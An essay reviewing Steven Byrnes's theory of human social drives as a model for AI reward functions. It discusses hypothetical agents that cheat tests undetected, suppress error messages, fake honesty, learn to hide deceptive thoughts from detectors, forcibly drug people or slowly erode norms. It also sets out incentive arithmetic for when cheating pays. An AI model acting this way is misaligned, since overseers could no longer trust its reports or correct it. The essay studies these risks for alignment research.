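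1. Human brains learn from an inborn reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.
2. In many people, this reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms.
3. Some reward function can therefore produce an intelligent agent that is not ruthless.
4. So it is worth finding out how the human one works and whether engineers can adapt it.

Byrnes expects powerful learning agents to be ruthless unless someone designs them otherwise. A ruthless agent, in his sense, lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he points out that engineers build powerful learning agents to find whatever actions maximize an objective. An agent with the harmless-sounding objective of making a person happy might forcibly drug the person.

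He also thinks researchers neglect the choice of objective. A program that teaches itself board games becomes excellent at winning Othello if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and excellent at losing if the two numbers are swapped. Yet by his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximize the reward.

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest, because people also have human bodies, human upbringings and limited power. To test it, we need to know what Byrnes thinks the human reward function contains.

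### A learner with a built-in teacher

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules set by the genes, including the inborn rewards.

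The researcher Adam Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that he thinks AI engineers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn, but have hardly explored which signals should train them. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, suited to what each species needs to learn. People and squirrels have similar learning subsystems, but people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things.

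An inborn rule can't refer directly to most of what people care about. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but no gene can contain the concept "scientist", and the steering subsystem has no built-in information about which neurons will come to represent it.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem from whatever the learning subsystem is representing. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter will gradually respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward joke, so the steering subsystem reacts to the joke without having an inborn concept of jokes.

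### Punishing lies or punishing getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. A developer may intend to penalize lying, but such a function can penalize only the lies somebody detects. The agent can therefore learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

Suppose a coding agent earns 0 for honestly reporting failure, 1 for cheating on its tests undetected, and −4 for cheating and getting caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating brings an average reward of

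(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

so cheating pays whenever p is below 20%. Doubling the penalty to −8 lowers this threshold to about 11%, but an agent that gets better at hiding will eventually pass it. If the agent instead lost 2 whenever it believed it was cheating, caught or not, cheating would never pay. To apply this penalty, though, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs.

Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this. *Social drives 1* gives the example of a person who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The person immediately feels pleased, although nothing in the outside world has changed.

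Rewards that depend on thoughts also help with dangers that are out of sight. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for a spider that a person knows is nearby but can't see. If penalties came only from the detector, a person who saw a spider could feel better by closing their eyes. The fear might carry over at first because the situations are similar, but learning would remove it. With a learning rate of 0.25, a value estimate of −5 for "spider nearby but unseen" would shrink to about −1.2 after five experiences without a penalty.

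In Byrnes's account, a Thought Assessor that has learned to predict the reaction to visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one. This response triggers a real penalty, which keeps the estimate for the hidden spider negative. An agent without such a mechanism could learn to avoid a penalty by not looking at its cause. For example, a coding agent that loses points only when error messages appear could learn to suppress the messages.

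### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes groups the rewards that people get from thinking about others into four kinds. They depend on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
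| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy alone could lead to the forced drugging in the earlier example, since it rewards other people's pleasure whether or not they want it. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this in people, who want others to see them as respectful and decent.

*Social drives 2* proposes that people also get a faint version of the reward from approval by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. This would let approval influence an agent even when no one is watching. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when wearing them alone. Byrnes guesses that people imagine such reactions perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

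Pride also differs from a goal about the future. An agent that wants people to end up in control could take power now and return it later, but one that wants people to remain in control, and takes pride in leaving them there, can't follow that plan. Byrnes adds that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character. They have no reason to manipulate the character into approving of them, because it doesn't exist, whereas an agent that wants as much real approval as possible does have a reason to manipulate people.

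### How long desires should keep changing

To illustrate a further problem, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega who offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, Omega will protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes lets a speck of dust get into the eye of an alien he can never meet. Byrnes accepts. By the tenth day, Omega is offering Byrnes's wife a bubble tea in exchange for a planet of happy aliens, and Byrnes refuses.

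An AI with a behaviourist reward function might start in the same way, by breaking a small rule without getting caught. The result is good for it, so it learns that secret rule-breaking is rewarded, and it goes on to worse offences. Byrnes's first bargain also went well, but he didn't learn to sacrifice aliens. He says this is partly because he feels displeasure when he thinks of them suffering.

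Byrnes proposes that the Thought Assessor that recognizes suffering updates only when the senses detect a real person. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't change. If it also updated when no one was there, a person could gradually learn that an absent friend's pain doesn't matter.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes corrects part of this account. He had come to associate kindness with pausing this kind of learning, but he now thinks a pause by itself produces phobias and excessive caution. A person who stopped updating their fear of dogs at age four would stay afraid of them. The reward protects the aliens because it depends on whether Byrnes believes they are happy.

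A designer must decide when to stop correcting an agent's desires. As the section on addiction explained, too much correction teaches the agent to exploit mistakes in the reward. But if the designer stops, the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing until its old desires no longer mean what they once did. For example, an agent might learn not to deceive "users" and then find that most of its messages go to other programs. Byrnes leans towards continuing the corrections, and hopes a capable agent would use foresight to protect the values it already has.

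### What neuroscience supports

The evidence for inborn social drives is good, at least in animals. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited. These circuits support a drive for company, which is different from compassion. He also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that many specific rules evolved there, but these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which may account for much of the variety.

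Songbirds are the clearest example of a brain computing a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. But the reward still depends on a sound the bird has made, so the experiments don't show that a brain rewards thoughts the way Byrnes proposes.

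Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis, and Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which suggests a brain can train many separate predictors. Byrnes says he knows of no one who has found the neurons that would class a person as friend or enemy. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute his first premise, that brains do reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

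*Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) treats pride, shame and guilt as evolved solutions to different problems. Pride encourages people to achieve things that others value. Shame limits the damage when others learn something discreditable, and guilt leads people to make amends when they have given too little weight to someone's welfare. A coding agent with something like shame might therefore hide a failed test, while one with something like guilt might report it and fix the program. Rewarding an agent for winning approval in general could encourage it to hide failures as well as to do work that people value.

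Steven Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* disputes Beren Millidge's view that empathy needs no special inborn reward. Millidge argues that empathy arises naturally once a brain has learned to predict its own rewards, because another person's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to treat similar things differently, such as tofu and feta. He thinks the resemblance would gradually lose its influence unless some real reward sustained it.

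In a study by psychologists at USC Dornsife, people came to care more about someone whose joy had become associated with a reward for themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. So ordinary reward can create some concern for another person. But the effect was subtle, and Byrnes's theory is consistent with it fading later. A longer follow-up would help distinguish between the two views.

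### Cruelty, and kindness without witnesses

Commenters on Byrnes's post about ruthless AI objected that people have often been cruel, citing examples such as Caesar's conquest of Gaul and factory farming. Byrnes answered that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not ruthless in his sense. His answer preserves his second premise but makes the conclusion less useful, because a developer needs an agent that treats strangers well too.

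Byrnes would have an AI permanently classify people as "friend" and would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. He admits that this might make it harder for the AI to understand people who feel spite. It may also remove something that makes norms work. When a commenter asked how approval could explain why people first began to punish norm-breakers, Byrnes's answer started with anger at someone who gets in the way, which his table lists under "enemy". He thinks an AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

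To show that some kindness needs no incentive, Byrnes describes Alice, a retired nurse alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know what Alice does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. This is plausible, but it is only a thought experiment, and we would expect kindness to be strongest between a mother and her child. The commenter he was answering agreed that people care about each other, but thought this care was usually too weak to overcome other incentives.

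Psychologists have debated whether such help is ever unselfish. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, contrasts the old view that we always hope to gain something by helping with his hypothesis that empathic concern makes another person's welfare a goal in itself. Byrnes's theory can accommodate both. The reward occurs in the helper's brain, but the desire it creates can be about the other person, just as people can really want children even though that desire evolved because it spread genes.

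Whether the desire has this form matters when there is an easier way to stop feeling bad. *Social drives 1* notes that a person who sees suffering can help, but can also look away, decide that the sufferer is unimportant, or invent a reason why the sufferer is fine. Byrnes thinks the pleasure of seeming compassionate is one reason people don't always choose these alternatives to helping. If so, the reward for sympathy depends on a second reward that discourages people from escaping the bad feeling without helping.

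### What happens when the agent is powerful

People may behave well largely because other people can catch and shame them. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously because he imagines getting caught when he is tempted to say something dishonest. A superintelligent AI might be so sure of escaping detection that it wouldn't imagine getting caught.

He replies that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about avoiding disapproval, though this is only one person's introspection. He offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample to the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, because he thinks Lee remained fairly humble through 30 years in power in Singapore. But others judge Lee's record differently, and one leader's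 example can't show how most people behave with unchecked power.

Power could also upset the balance between sympathy and approval. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy would lead an AI to force pleasure on everyone and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. A small example shows why this may not hold. Suppose an agent scores each plan by multiplying the pleasure it gives a person by a sympathy weight w, and then adding everything else, including effort, pride and shame:

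| Plan | Pleasure for the person | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask what they want and help | 4 | −1 |
| Drug them without consent | 10 | −11 |

The agent helps if w is between 0.25 and about 1.67. Below that range it leaves the person alone, and above it the agent drugs them. If a more capable agent invents a drug that gives 100 units of pleasure, drugging the person becomes the best plan for any w above 0.11, and no weight makes the agent ask and help. If its shame grew in the same proportion, to −110, the agent would again help for weights between 0.25 and about 1.14. A balance that holds in people could therefore fail in a stronger agent unless its restraints grow with its abilities.

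The restraints might also weaken gradually. An AI that respected social norms but also wanted to maximize pleasure could shift the norms a little each year until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes hopes that an AI with foresight would recognize this pattern and disapprove of it, but he doesn't know how to guarantee that.

### What upbringing contributes

*Alignment is social*, a paper on lessons from human societies, treats getting self-interested people to act for others' good as a basic problem for every society. On this view, laws, customs and the threat of punishment may explain much of the good behavior that Byrnes credits to inborn reward. Byrnes accepts that making a kind person might require a human body and a childhood in a human community, at human speed. He calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof".

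Byrnes's own theory gives culture a large role, because a reward for approval makes people follow the norms of their friends and idols, whether those norms favour honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding. He thinks personality differences within a culture come mostly from differences in inborn drives, and cites heritability research. But such studies compare people who grew up in broadly similar conditions, so they can't show how the same drives would develop in an AI trained in a data centre.

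Unlike a parent, a developer could choose whom an AI admires, but Byrnes doubts that this advantage would be enough. If the AI wants a particular person's approval, seeming honest will be easier to learn than being honest, because the person's reaction depends on how the AI comes across.

Byrnes prefers to start with something the AI enjoys for its own sake. In his example, a man who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers and then takes pride in being one of them. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might likewise come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even with people who don't want to hear it. The idea appeals to him partly because it is how he explains his own honesty. He admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand one of its steps.

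### Rewarding thoughts can change the thoughts

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts gives the agent a reason to change those thoughts. A coding agent that loses points for believing it is cheating could stop cheating, or it could come to represent the same act as "simplifying the tests". Human social feelings have a similar weakness, since people sometimes persuade themselves that a suffering person is fine.

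Byrnes warns that if developers found a signal of deceit inside a model, deleting the model and repeating the same training would produce the same result. Training against the signal would teach the model to hide its thoughts, a risk the previous section described for monitors of emotion. Even so, in February 2026 Byrnes published what he called a "highly contingent" defence of using such signals in training.

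The brain may limit the problem by regularly checking its predictors against reality. For example, a person who has decided that a friend is fine may see the friend cry the next day. A developer could likewise retrain the detector on cases where people have established whether the agent was cheating. But if the agent can tell these cases from the rest, it may think honestly only in those cases.

Another commenter on the post about ruthless AI argued that people evolved real kindness because others are good at spotting pretence, and that developers could select AIs in the same way. Byrnes answered that developers normally write a reward function rather than evolve one, so the pressures that shaped human drives may not apply. Developers could instead search over many reward functions, as Singh and colleagues did with simple agents. But the search would favour real kindness only if faking it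 were harder than having it, and a superintelligent AI might find faking easy.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

Byrnes worries mainly about a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, through continual reinforcement learning and planning. He doesn't expect today's language models to be ruthless by default, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and most people are not ruthless. He still held this view in a July 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

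*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more hopeful. It suggests that simulating other people brings some desire to give them what they want, so a model that learns to simulate people well may acquire much of this desire too. But the human text that models learn from also contains harmful patterns, and the desperation that increased cheating in Claude probably came from that text.

Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI would have to learn from the consequences of its actions, whatever it started from. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could build one new science on top of another, as people have since 30,000 BC. Language models can already find new mathematical proofs, so they do more than repeat their training text, but building new sciences would be a much longer process. Byrnes argues that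 the models would need a standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. The more they learned by that standard, the less the human text they were trained on would influence them.

Some commenters thought developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character as it learned. If the human text counts as one unit of training and the model goes through 99 more units by itself, the human text is only 1% of the total. If a tenth of every new unit is character training, character training stays close to 10% of the total. However, it may have less than a tenth of the influence, especially if good character keeps reducing the rewards the model earns from the rest of its training.

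Byrnes says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a powerful AI by reinforcement learning alone, without human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. That result would count against his view, but the test would have to rule out an AI that was only pretending not to be ruthless.

Byrnes's distinction between lying and getting caught already partly applies to language models. After training a model on text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, often using another model to score its answers against written principles. A scoring model that sees only the answer can't penalize a deception it fails to notice. One reader of the proposal pointed out that researchers spend little effort comparing reward functions for language models. That comparison would be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain and about where superintelligence will come from.

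### What an engineer can do with an existence proof

If Byrnes's first two premises are right, some intelligent agents can learn from reward without becoming ruthless. But an engineer can't infer from them how likely a new agent is to turn out well, because humans are only one kind of learner, raised by other humans and roughly equal to one another in power. The human reward function may also be too complicated to copy, or may work only alongside drives that nobody would want in a machine.

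A safe agent doesn't have to resemble a person. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. A coding agent that reliably reports its failures doesn't need pride or sympathy. Byrnes agrees that human drives are only a starting point, and says it would be surprising if the best plan imitated biology.

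Human social feelings are useful as a source of mechanisms to test. An engineer could give simple agents chances to cheat unobserved and compare three penalties. The first would depend only on detected cheating. The second would depend on a fixed detector that reads the agent's internal states, and the third on the same kind of detector, which the engineer keeps correcting with confirmed cases. The engineer could then make the agents more capable in stages and record when each penalty stops working. The engineer would also need a separate hidden record of every cheat, because an agent that had learned to fool the detector would otherwise look honest.
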